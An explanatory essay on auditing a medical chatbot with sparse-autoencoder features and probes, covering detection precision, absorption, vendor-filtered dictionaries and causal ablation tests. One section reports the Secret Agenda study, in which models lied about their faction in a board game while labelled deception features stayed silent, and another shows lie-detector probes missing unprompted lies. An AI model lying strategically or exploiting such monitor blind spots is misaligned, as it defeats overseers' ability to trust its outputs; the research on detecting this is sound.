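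Instructions to write something deceptive can be legitimate. For example, a clinic might ask its chatbot to write five convincing health myths for a staff quiz. A deception feature could be strongly active throughout the answer, even though the answer is what the clinic wanted.

### The nearest published tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of a feature labelled "medical misinformation" against doctors' verdicts on a set of answers. Existing SAEs trained on medical text have features for clinical subjects. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers and found features for concepts such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations". They tested how well each label predicted which texts would activate the feature, but not whether those texts were correct.

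Even research on ordinary text classifiers rarely includes doctors' judgments. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) reports that none of the studies it covered had experts evaluate the direct identification of misinformation. It also notes that simple classifiers struggle because the truth of a health claim depends on context and detailed medical knowledge.

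The closest test of features in medicine comes from a hackathon, where a team used a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model read a multiple-choice medical question with a student's answer and had to judge whether the student was right. The team trained four kinds of classifier to predict the model's mistakes from its active features. On 406 test questions, all four were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 55% to 65%, so the features probably carried some signal, but the team called the accuracy insufficient.

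The labels were a poor guide to which features helped. One of the most useful was "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions". This sounds like a warning, but the feature was mostly active on questions the model could answer, so its activation was weak evidence that the reply was right. The team also steered with a feature labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures". One strength slightly reduced the rate of made-up answers from a baseline of 26%, while weaker settings raised it to as much as 75%. The label would not lead an auditor to expect either effect.

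The hackathon team was following *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether small Gemma models recognise the basketball players, films, cities and songs they are asked about. The paper found one feature that was active almost only on names the model knew facts about, and another that was active on unfamiliar names, including misspelt or invented ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The team found no such clear division for diseases. It suspected that its questions had sorted known from unknown diseases badly, and that a single layer was not enough.

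Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that could predict a wrong answer before the model began to write it. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". An auditor searching the dictionary for "misinformation" would not have found this feature. It seems to track uncertainty, so it would be more useful for catching guesses than for catching a myth the model has learned as fact.

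Trained probes have done better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect hallucinations, the plausible but false details that models make up. They used a Claude model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers, then trained the probes on the results. On medical questions that were not in the training data, a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model reached 0.91. Measures based on the model's uncertainty reached about 0.65 at best.

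At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the stronger probe found 71% of the made-up details. The labels were imperfect, which limits what these scores can show. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged.

Answer A shows what this kind of probe is liable to miss. Vitamin D is real and so is measles, and the false part is the claim that one cures the other. Obeso and colleagues name such errors, in which real things stand in a false relation, as the main limitation of their approach, although their labelling system sometimes marked whole phrases and so caught a few. The figures also count single details and not whole answers. If a reply contains 20 correct details and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. (This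 treats the details as independent, which they won't quite be.)

### How many of the flags would be right?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when false answers are rare. Suppose the clinic's chatbot writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are false. Suppose also that the feature has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers, a better combination than any of the medical results above. It would flag 80 false answers and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged answers would be false, a precision of about 14%.

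In general, if $p$ is the share of answers that are false, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1 - p)}.$$

Now suppose 20% of the answers are false, perhaps because the clinic audits only replies to questions that repeat a popular myth. The feature then flags 1,600 of 2,000 false answers and 400 of 8,000 sound ones, so its precision rises to 80%. The table repeats the calculation with rates from the two medical tests. The figures for the hackathon classifiers assume that the classifiers made both kinds of mistake equally often, and the percentages for the entity probe refer to details instead of answers.

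| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision if 1% are false | Precision if 20% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature in the example | 80% | 5% | 14% | 80% |
| Stronger entity probe on medical text | 71% | 10% | 7% | 64% |
| Hackathon classifiers | 60% | 40% | 1.5% | 27% |

A precision of 14% is far too low to justify blocking answers automatically or reporting that the chatbot spread misinformation 575 times. The feature can still help decide which answers a doctor should read first. A doctor who reads the 575 flagged answers will find 80 false ones, whereas 575 answers picked at random would contain about six. If answers with stronger activation are more likely to be false, which the clinic can check on graded answers, the doctor can read those with the strongest activation first and stop when time runs out.

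We can't tell from these scores which of the four things the feature tracks. If exactly 575 of the 10,000 answers discussed false cures, and 80 of those were false, a feature that tracked only the topic would be active on all 575 and have the same sensitivity, false-alarm rate and precision as before. It would help the doctor find the answers about false cures. But if the clinic then audited only those answers, the feature would flag every one of them, so the false-alarm rate would be 100% and precision would stay at 14%.

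The clinic can find out with near-miss pairs like A and B. If ties count as half, the topic feature would have an AUROC of about 0.88 over all 10,000 answers but 0.5 on the pairs.

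## If no warning feature fires, is the answer clean?

The clinic's feature in the last example flagged 575 of 10,000 answers. Of the 9,425 it did not flag, 20 are false. That number is so small only because the example assumed a sensitivity of 80%. In practice, features with promising labels have failed to activate while a model told an obvious lie.

### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the board game Secret Hitler, whose players belong to secret factions, into a test where a lie is easy to recognise. The model receives an invented transcript of the first five rounds and takes over in round six as the Fascist Leader, who wins by becoming president. Two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it claims to be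 a Liberal.

All 38 models in the test lied at least once. Models played between 2 and 30 games each, so the lying rates for individual models are rough. The prompt also includes the instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results don't measure how often models lie without such encouragement. The game does provide clear lies for testing features.

The researchers searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for features with labels related to words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They then checked which were active during the lies.

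| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | silent in most |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | silent in most |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | silent in most |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | silent in most |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

The paper says "most" without giving a count. It also doesn't show what the secrecy feature does when a model tells the truth in the same game. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the feature may have been responding to the subject of the game rather than to the lie.

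DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to use steering to stop the lying. They used a tool from Goodfire to turn more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B up and down, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model kept lying. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent.

The results were more encouraging when the researchers ignored the feature labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade or refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in plots of the feature activations. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". An answer that places a trade is likely to contain quantities and trading code, so the clusters may reflect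 little more than the text of the answers. The researchers also sorted the answers by whether the model traded, which is not the same as whether it lied.

### Labels, features or examples?

The labels may have been accurate and still misled the researchers. A label such as "falsehoods in political speech", like "medical misinformation", may only name a subject, and a model that is lying doesn't usually write about lying. In one game, Gemma 2 lied by writing, "I am a Liberal. I share your commitment to open governance". We have no particular reason to expect a feature for the subject of deception to be active on that text.

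A lie detector that used all the features in a dictionary did almost as well as one that used the raw activations, but both were poor, which suggests that the features themselves were not the main problem. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using Gemma 2 27B and a dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained linear probes on a mixture of lies that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. When the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, the probes had an AUROC of 0.67 with either input. On the other three kinds, they scored 0.35 to 0.51 with raw activations and 0.31 to 0.48 with features.

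Probes trained on the same kind of lie as the test did better, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.92 across both activations and features. These probes also had the advantage of reading the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive. Even so, the comparison suggests that the choice of training examples matters more than the choice between activations and features.

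The game may also be a poor example of deception. A model might represent its false statements as moves in a game rather than as lies, just as few people would call a poker player who bluffs a liar. DeLeeuw and colleagues cannot rule this out. The most likely fault, though, is the search by label, because it could produce the same lack of warnings even if every feature worked and every label was accurate.

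### How a dictionary can miss a concept

Even if an auditor chooses features more carefully, a bad answer can still activate none of them. One possible cause is that the dictionary has no feature for the relevant concept. SAEs tend to learn features for common concepts first, so a clinic's rule against recommending doses may be too rare in the training text to get one.

A feature can also exist but be hard to find because its label is missing or incomplete. Neuronpedia lists feature 44875 in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B without a label. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes influential features that are active on punctuation or special tokens, whose automatic labels typically name the token but omit the information about context that the feature carries.

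The dictionary may split one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with two features for tokens that begin with the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower case. An auditor who knew only the first feature would miss every one that begins with a lower-case l. Similarly, "medical misinformation" might split into separate features for vaccine hoaxes, miracle cures and diet myths.

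Goodfire also found "echo" features, which are active on similar inputs. The usual sparsity penalty is the same for one feature at full strength as for two at half strength, so it doesn't discourage splitting. In the running example, a value of 1.5 on answer A sets off the alarm because it is above the threshold of 1.0. If two echo features split that value equally, each reaches only 0.75 and neither sets off the alarm. The auditor can fix this by adding up related features, if they find them all.

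In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a narrower feature fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S. It did this fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A separate feature for that word fired instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. In a simplified case, let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The SAE has to rebuild $s + t$. With two separate features, each has a value of 1, so the penalty is 2. With one combined feature,

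$$s + t = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}},$$

the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the combined feature, and the general one stays silent on "short".

The model itself still had the information that "short" begins with S. Ablating the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

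A general misinformation feature could therefore fail on the best-known myths, because those are common enough to have features of their own. If the dictionary has a feature for the claim that vitamin D cures measles, the general feature may not fire on answer A while still firing on obscure false cures. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They warn against relying on single features to track bias or deception.

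A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to keep the general features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this substantially reduces absorption and splitting but doesn't solve every problem with SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection in the Secret Agenda study, uses this design.

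The information may lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, $h - \hat{h}$, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error therefore has structure, some of which probably comes from concepts that the dictionary hasn't learned.

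A bigger dictionary gives limited help, because large SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as small ones. A probe on the raw activation avoids this problem. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on work at Google DeepMind, reports that probes for harmful requests did significantly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks when they used only the SAE's reconstruction.

Some behaviour may involve many features at once, none of them strongly. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested MedGemma-27B, a medical model, on 1,273 exam questions, with and without a hint that most of the user's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases, the model switched from the right answer to the suggested one.

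The researchers suppressed the few features that had changed most, which corrected none of the 135. Subtracting the average change in the whole activation at one layer corrected 21.9%. This fits the idea that following the hint depends on many small changes, though suppression can fail for other reasons. If ten features each reach 0.3, an alarm that checks each feature against a threshold of 1.0 won't fire, even though they add up to 3.

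### The right feature at the wrong token

A working feature can also appear inactive because the auditor reads it in the wrong place. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three open models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. In one version, the model replied freely. In the other, the same description was followed by instructions to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to hospital as an emergency).

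For each model, the researchers picked three features that were active on medical prompts and rarely active on others. In at least 98% of cases, these features were most active within the patient's story. All three were inactive at the last token before the model chose its answer letter, in every case and every model. An auditor who checked these features only at that token would find no sign that the model was answering a medical question.

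Some medical information was still there. The researchers trained probes to tell emergencies from other cases and compared the two positions.

| Model | AUROC on the patient's story | AUROC just before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

In the two Gemma models, a probe could still recover much of the information about how urgent the patient's case was at a token where the medical features were inactive. In Qwen, the probe did little better than chance. The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 12B. In all 60 cases, its descriptions at the token before the answer letter were mainly about the multiple-choice format and secondarily about medicine.

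These features track medicine in general rather than urgency or error, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues say they are not a validated clinical monitor. Even so, an audit that finds no active features should list which tokens it checked, because checking only the last token can miss what the model picked up from the patient's story.

### Features that the vendor removed

An outside auditor usually depends on a feature dictionary built by someone else, who may have removed some features on purpose. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) reports that the company removed about 30% of the features from its public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so the number removed for their content is unknown. Goodfire says on its safety page that it filtered out features associated with dangerous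 content, explicit material and malicious behaviour.

Downloading the dictionary doesn't avoid this problem, because Goodfire also removed "toxic features" from the downloadable version for Llama 3.3 70B. The filtering was incomplete, since Neuronpedia still lists a feature in that dictionary labelled "provide harmful output".

Goodfire removed features to prevent misuse, which is a reasonable concern. Anyone who can turn up a feature for criminal content may be able to make the model write more of it. But these are also some of the features an auditor would most want to watch, and the results look the same whether a feature was removed or didn't fire. The steering tests in the Secret Agenda study used Goodfire's tool, so they could not have included any deception features the company had removed.

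Goodfire offered safety researchers access to the removed features on request. An auditor using any vendor's dictionary should ask for at least the labels of the working features the vendor removed and how many there were. A vendor that won't release the features could run the auditor's answers through the full dictionary and return only the activations. The auditor could then check for warnings but couldn't use the features to steer the model.

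### How much weight to give silence

Silence is useful evidence if the feature would probably have been active on a bad answer. The auditor can measure this by planting answers known to be bad among the others and counting how many the feature misses. Let $m$ be this miss rate (one minus the sensitivity), $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of all answers that are false. The share of silent answers that are false is then

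$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}.$$

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 5%, as in the earlier example.

| Miss rate | Silent answers that are false, if 1% of all answers are | If 20% of all answers are |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 95% | 1% | 20% |

In the last row, the feature stays inactive on 95% of false answers and 95% of sound ones, so the auditor can't use its inactivity to tell them apart. The clinic could still truthfully report that the feature stayed inactive on 95% of its answers, so that figure means little without the miss rate.

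The planted answers need to resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, because easy examples can be misleading. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe used as a lie detector almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies the model was instructed to tell. But it caught only 9% of the lies an 8-billion-parameter model told without instructions, and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The lies it missed were subtle, so according to the paper these results aren't strong evidence that the detector is broken. Still, an auditor who had planted only instructed lies would have reported a miss rate close to zero.

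The best test cases are false answers that the chatbot wrote by itself and doctors later caught. The auditor should test each kind of error separately, since a feature that detects false cures may miss wrong doses. If the feature misses 10 of 50 planted answers, the true miss rate could be from about 11% to 33%.

A doctor should also read a random sample of the answers on which the feature didn't fire. This check doesn't depend on how realistic the planted answers are. If a sample of 300 contains no false claims, probably fewer than 1% of all the answers on which the feature didn't fire contain one. The clinic's report might then read: "The feature didn't fire on 9,425 answers. In tests, it missed 10 of 50 false cures and 31 of 50 wrong doses. A doctor read a random sample of 300 of the 9,425 answers and found no false claims."

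## Does the feature cause the answer?

A feature can reliably detect false answers without helping to produce them. Suppose a doctor reads the answers that the clinic's feature flagged and finds that they are false far more often than answers in a random sample. The clinic's managers may now want to report that the chatbot gave answer A because its "medical misinformation" feature was active, or to switch the feature off in the hope that the chatbot will stop giving such answers. Both plans assume that the feature helps to produce the false answers, which the doctor's finding doesn't show.

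### Why a predictor need not be a cause

A feature that is more active on wrong answers does not necessarily cause them. It may track how hard the question is, in which case removing it would not make the question easier. It may also track a topic or prompt format on which the model often fails, or it may carry information that later layers never use.

The feature's direction gives an early clue. When a model chooses between two answers, the feature's direct contribution to the choice is

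$$c = z\, d \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $d$ is its decoder direction, and $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the directions the model uses to score the two answers. In the toy example, $z = 1.5$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If the difference between the two answer directions is $(0.4, -0.3, 1)$, then $c = 1.5 \times (0.24 - 0.24 + 0) = 0$. The feature is well above the alarm threshold of 1.0, yet it pushes the model towards neither answer. It could still have an effect through later layers, which this formula ignores.

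Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the features that best detect something in a text are rarely the ones that change what the model writes. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each an input score and an output score. The input score is high when the tokens that activate the feature are also the ones its direction promotes. The output score is high when strongly raising the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", makes the promoted tokens much more likely. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between.

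One feature detects the word "primary". Raising it moderately didn't make the model write about anything primary, and raising it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Raising a feature for hair, from a much later layer, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Auditors usually pick features by labels written from the passages that activate them, and those labels are little help in predicting how a feature will affect the model's output.

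Arad and colleagues improved steering by choosing features by output score. Their score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

A feature can also track an instruction without helping the model follow it. *Symbol concept dissociation in SAE steering* describes a Gemma model fine-tuned to follow personality settings. The features that tracked the setting in the prompt were almost entirely different from those that seemed to help produce the matching behaviour. Similarly, a feature that is active on the clinic's instruction never to recommend a dose may not affect whether the chatbot obeys it.

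### How ablation and steering test for a cause

To find out whether the misinformation feature produces false answers, the auditor can ablate it and rerun the same questions. If some false answers become correct, the feature may have been necessary for those errors. The auditor can also steer the model by raising the feature's activation on questions the model answers correctly, then check whether it starts to make false claims.

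Almost any edit will change some answers, though. When a model is nearly undecided between two options, even a small, unrelated edit can change which one it gives. So the auditor needs to repeat the test with random features that are active on the same texts and about as strongly. If ablating the misinformation feature corrects 12 of 100 false answers and ablating a random one corrects 11, the auditor has no reason to conclude that the misinformation feature caused the false answers.

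The auditor also has to count the correct answers that the edit spoils. Suppose ablation fixes 12% of false answers and spoils 12% of correct ones. Of the clinic's 10,000 answers, 100 are false, so ablation would fix 12 answers and spoil 1,188.

Some promising results lack a comparison with random features. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with features that are most active around words typical of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on one set of medical exam questions and from 70.8% to 73.9% on questions about research abstracts. Liu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, so steering with random features at the same strength might raise accuracy just as much.

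### Errors on multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same features predict a model's errors and influence its answers. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice datasets covering common sense, science, medicine, fact-checking and popular misconceptions. They varied the prompt format, the order of the options and how the model had to reply, which produced 1.47 million prompts.

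They then trained classifiers on up to 1,000 SAE features to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, the classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.715, ranging from 0.63 to 0.87 across datasets. The average was only 0.57 on the tokens of the question itself, so most of the signal appeared after the model had processed the answer options.

Some of that signal could come from the format of a multiple-choice test, so the researchers screened the features for artifacts. They measured how far each feature's activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the options, and the topic or wording of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of these four measures. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this screen and some further requirements, such as helping to predict errors on at least two datasets. From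 the 300 best, the researchers chose 55 whose directions had a large or consistent direct effect on the choice of answer, as calculated with the formula for $c$ above.

They edited one feature at a time, on the test prompts where it was most active. They made five edits to each feature–prompt pair: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The table shows the results of editing the tokens of the question or the options.

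| | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35 (0.189%) | 8 (0.058%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 (0.158%) | 13 (0.089%) |
| Feature–prompt pairs with a correction | 14 of 8,256 | 8 of 5,709 |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of the answers that were initially wrong or right. The selected features corrected about three times as large a share of wrong answers as the random ones did, and the reported confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. But both shares are tiny, and the selected features made as many right answers wrong as they corrected.

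Counting pairs instead of edits removes most of the selected features' advantage. About 0.17% of the selected pairs and 0.14% of the random pairs produced any correction. The selected features did better mainly because, when they worked on a prompt, several of the five edits corrected the answer. They may have a more reliable effect on a few prompts, but 14 pairs are weak evidence for this.

The selected features also moved the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one slightly more than random features did. But the same feature could push the model towards the right answer in one prompt format and away from it in another, so it probably doesn't cause errors in general.

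Features predicted errors better at the last token of the prompt than on the question or the options. At that token, the selected features corrected 0.16% of wrong answers and the random ones corrected 0.35%. So few answers changed that the difference could be chance, but there is no evidence here that better prediction of errors came with more control over the answers.

### A rival detector and the screen

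Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a published method for detecting hallucinations from SAE features. Their version predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.775. Classifiers built on 100 random active features reached 0.761, so selecting features carefully added very little. Information about errors seems to be spread so widely that almost any hundred features contain some of it.

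Of the 711 features that HalluSAE used, 95.5% failed the artifact screen in every setting where the method selected them. The screen is relative, and each of its four rankings fails 20% of features. If the rankings were unrelated, 59% of features would fail in any one setting, however clean the dictionary was ($1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$). HalluSAE's features are clearly more tied to format and topic than most, but the figure doesn't show that 95.5% of them track only format and topic.

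Editing HalluSAE's features shifted the model's preferences at the last token by an average of 1.76, compared with 0.15 for the selected features and 0.24 for random ones. But 3,650 edits corrected only 5 wrong answers and made 9 right answers wrong. A large effect on the model's preferences is therefore not enough to show that a feature causes the errors it predicts.

The models in these tests are small and weak. On average, they answered 44% and 59% of the questions correctly. On the medical dataset they got 6% and 12% right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers examined only four layers and multiple-choice questions. Such questions make the model's preference easy to measure, but answering them is little like answering a chatbot user's question about measles. Editing one feature at a time would also miss a cause spread over many features, as Ayadi and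 Hautli-Janisz's results for MedGemma suggest.

### A feature that did change answers

Single features do sometimes affect the answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied a version of MedGemma that answers questions about chest X-rays and sometimes changes its answer when a question is reworded. One feature was strongly active on formal questions, such as "Is there evidence of X?", and nearly inactive on casual ones, such as "Can you see X?". It was also weak on "Any evidence of X here?", so it wasn't just detecting the word "evidence".

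The researchers took 158 pairs of questions where rewording had flipped the model's answer between yes and no. Removing the change in this one feature undid an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference and reversed 23 of the flips. The same edit had almost no effect on 158 other pairs where the answer had stayed the same.

They then ablated the feature on every question, and the share of questions with a flipped answer fell from 15.6% to 10.8%. Ablating a control feature with a similar average activation lowered it only to 15.4%, and ablating the five other features that best predicted flips, all at once, lowered it to 14.1%. This is good evidence that the formality feature helps cause the inconsistency, though more than one control feature would have made the comparison stronger.

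The feature doesn't seem to cause wrong answers in general. Removing it made the model more consistent but lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting each question into one standard form, which needs no access to the model's internals, reduced flips to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by about half as much as removing the feature did.

### Missed hazards in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a more dangerous kind of error. They gave two open models 400 patient descriptions and messages. Three physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a drug interaction, and the other 256 were benign. The models replied in free text, whereas Fraile Navarro and colleagues had found medical features inactive just before the answer when the reply was an answer letter.

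One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. They put the gap at 53 percentage points, the difference between the AUROC and the sensitivity.

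That number is an AUROC minus a sensitivity, which are different measures. It also depends on how the researchers scored the replies. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt had told the model that it was helping a care coordinator, so it often wrote about contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which didn't count. With a better list of phrases, sensitivity rose to 73%, which means about 40 of the 79 hazards had been wrongly counted as missed. The researchers report this and reduce the gap to 25 points.

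### Was the probe detecting hazards or authors?

A more basic problem is that the probe could score well by distinguishing physician-written cases from real messages. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patient encounters. The invented cases probably differ from the real messages in length, tidiness and vocabulary.

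A probe that flagged every physician-written case and no others would catch 132 of 144 hazards (92% sensitivity) and wrongly flag 68 of 256 benign cases (27%), giving an AUROC of 0.83. So the source of the text can't explain all of the 0.982 AUROC, but it could explain a good part of it.

The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing. This suggests the words in each case were nearly enough to separate the two groups. Those words may be medical, such as the names of dangerous drugs, or may reflect the author's style. Either way, the score is weak evidence that the model had identified which patients were in danger.

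Basu and colleagues don't discuss this confound. They note that few of the real messages contained hazards, but only as a limit on how far the results generalise. A simple check would be to train and test the probe on the physician-written cases alone, which include 132 hazards and 68 benign cases.

### Why the SAE corrected nothing

To try to correct the missed hazards, the researchers trained an SAE on Qwen's layer 14 and found 3,695 features whose activation differed between hazards and benign cases. They set the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards to their average level when the model correctly detected a hazard, and then to twice that level. Neither setting corrected any misses or disrupted any correct detections.

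The SAE was probably too poor for a fair test. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. The SAE in the X-ray study has the same number of features but only about 77 active at a time. The SAEs in Hugging Face's *Safety Dictionary Top-K* were trained on 500 million tokens and keep 64 features active. With 1,455 active, a feature is unlikely to stand for one clear concept. The 3,695 "hazard features" also make up almost a quarter of the dictionary.

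Neuronpedia's *Qwen2.5-7B-IT* page lists a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 11, released in September 2025, although the researchers write that no ready-made SAE existed for this model. They accept that a better SAE might have isolated the hazards more effectively.

Editing random features had no effect either, so the control can't show that the hazard features were the wrong ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But the edit replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few replies. The edit may have been too weak or may never have taken effect.

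Steering worked better without the SAE. For this method, the researchers averaged the activations for caught hazards and for missed hazards separately, then added the difference between the two averages at layer 23.

| Edit to Qwen | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
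| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Difference direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At strength 1, the difference direction was no better than a random one. At strength 5, it gained a net 10 cases while the random direction lost 6, which suggests a real effect. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

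Even the best result leaves 76% of the misses uncorrected, and it may be too favourable because the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. The reported corrections also cover only hazards, where a model that told every patient to call an ambulance would correct all 79 misses. They don't show how many benign messages the steered model would call urgent.

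### Models built from named concepts

Researchers use SAEs to find concepts in a model that has already been trained, with mixed success. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in models for images and text, most SAE features are hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and that the concepts users want are often missing. In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the concepts before training and make the output depend on them, so they don't need to search for concepts afterward.

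The largest test of this idea on language so far involves Steerling-8B, the second model in the triage study. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, it splits its internal state into three parts. About 33,000 "known" concepts come from a list with human-chosen names. The model learns about 100,000 "discovered" concepts by itself, and a residual holds whatever is left. The score for a possible next token $v$ is then a simple sum, which in outline is

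$$s_v = \sum_{c} a_c\, (u_v \cdot e_c) + u_v \cdot r.$$

Here $a_c$ is how active concept $c$ is, $e_c$ is the direction it contributes, $u_v$ is the direction that scores the token, and $r$ is the residual. Suppose the token "ambulance" has a score of 4.0, made up of 2.5 from a known concept for emergencies, 1.0 from a discovered concept and 0.5 from the residual. Setting the emergency concept to zero lowers the score to 1.5.

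This is an advantage over an ordinary model, where an auditor can only estimate how much a feature contributes after all the later layers. But the sum covers only the last step, so an auditor can't tell from it why the emergency concept was active or whether its name is right. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, but this figure combines the known and the discovered ones. An auditor who edits only the known concepts may leave much of the computation unchanged.

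That may be one reason concept steering failed in the triage study. On the physician-written cases, Steerling missed 85 hazards and caught 47. The researchers chose 20 known concepts associated with each type of hazard and set them to various levels. The best fixed level was zero, which means suppressing the hazard concepts corrected more misses than raising them. Suppressing them corrected 17 of the 85 misses but turned 25 of the 47 correct detections into misses. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference was not statistically significant.

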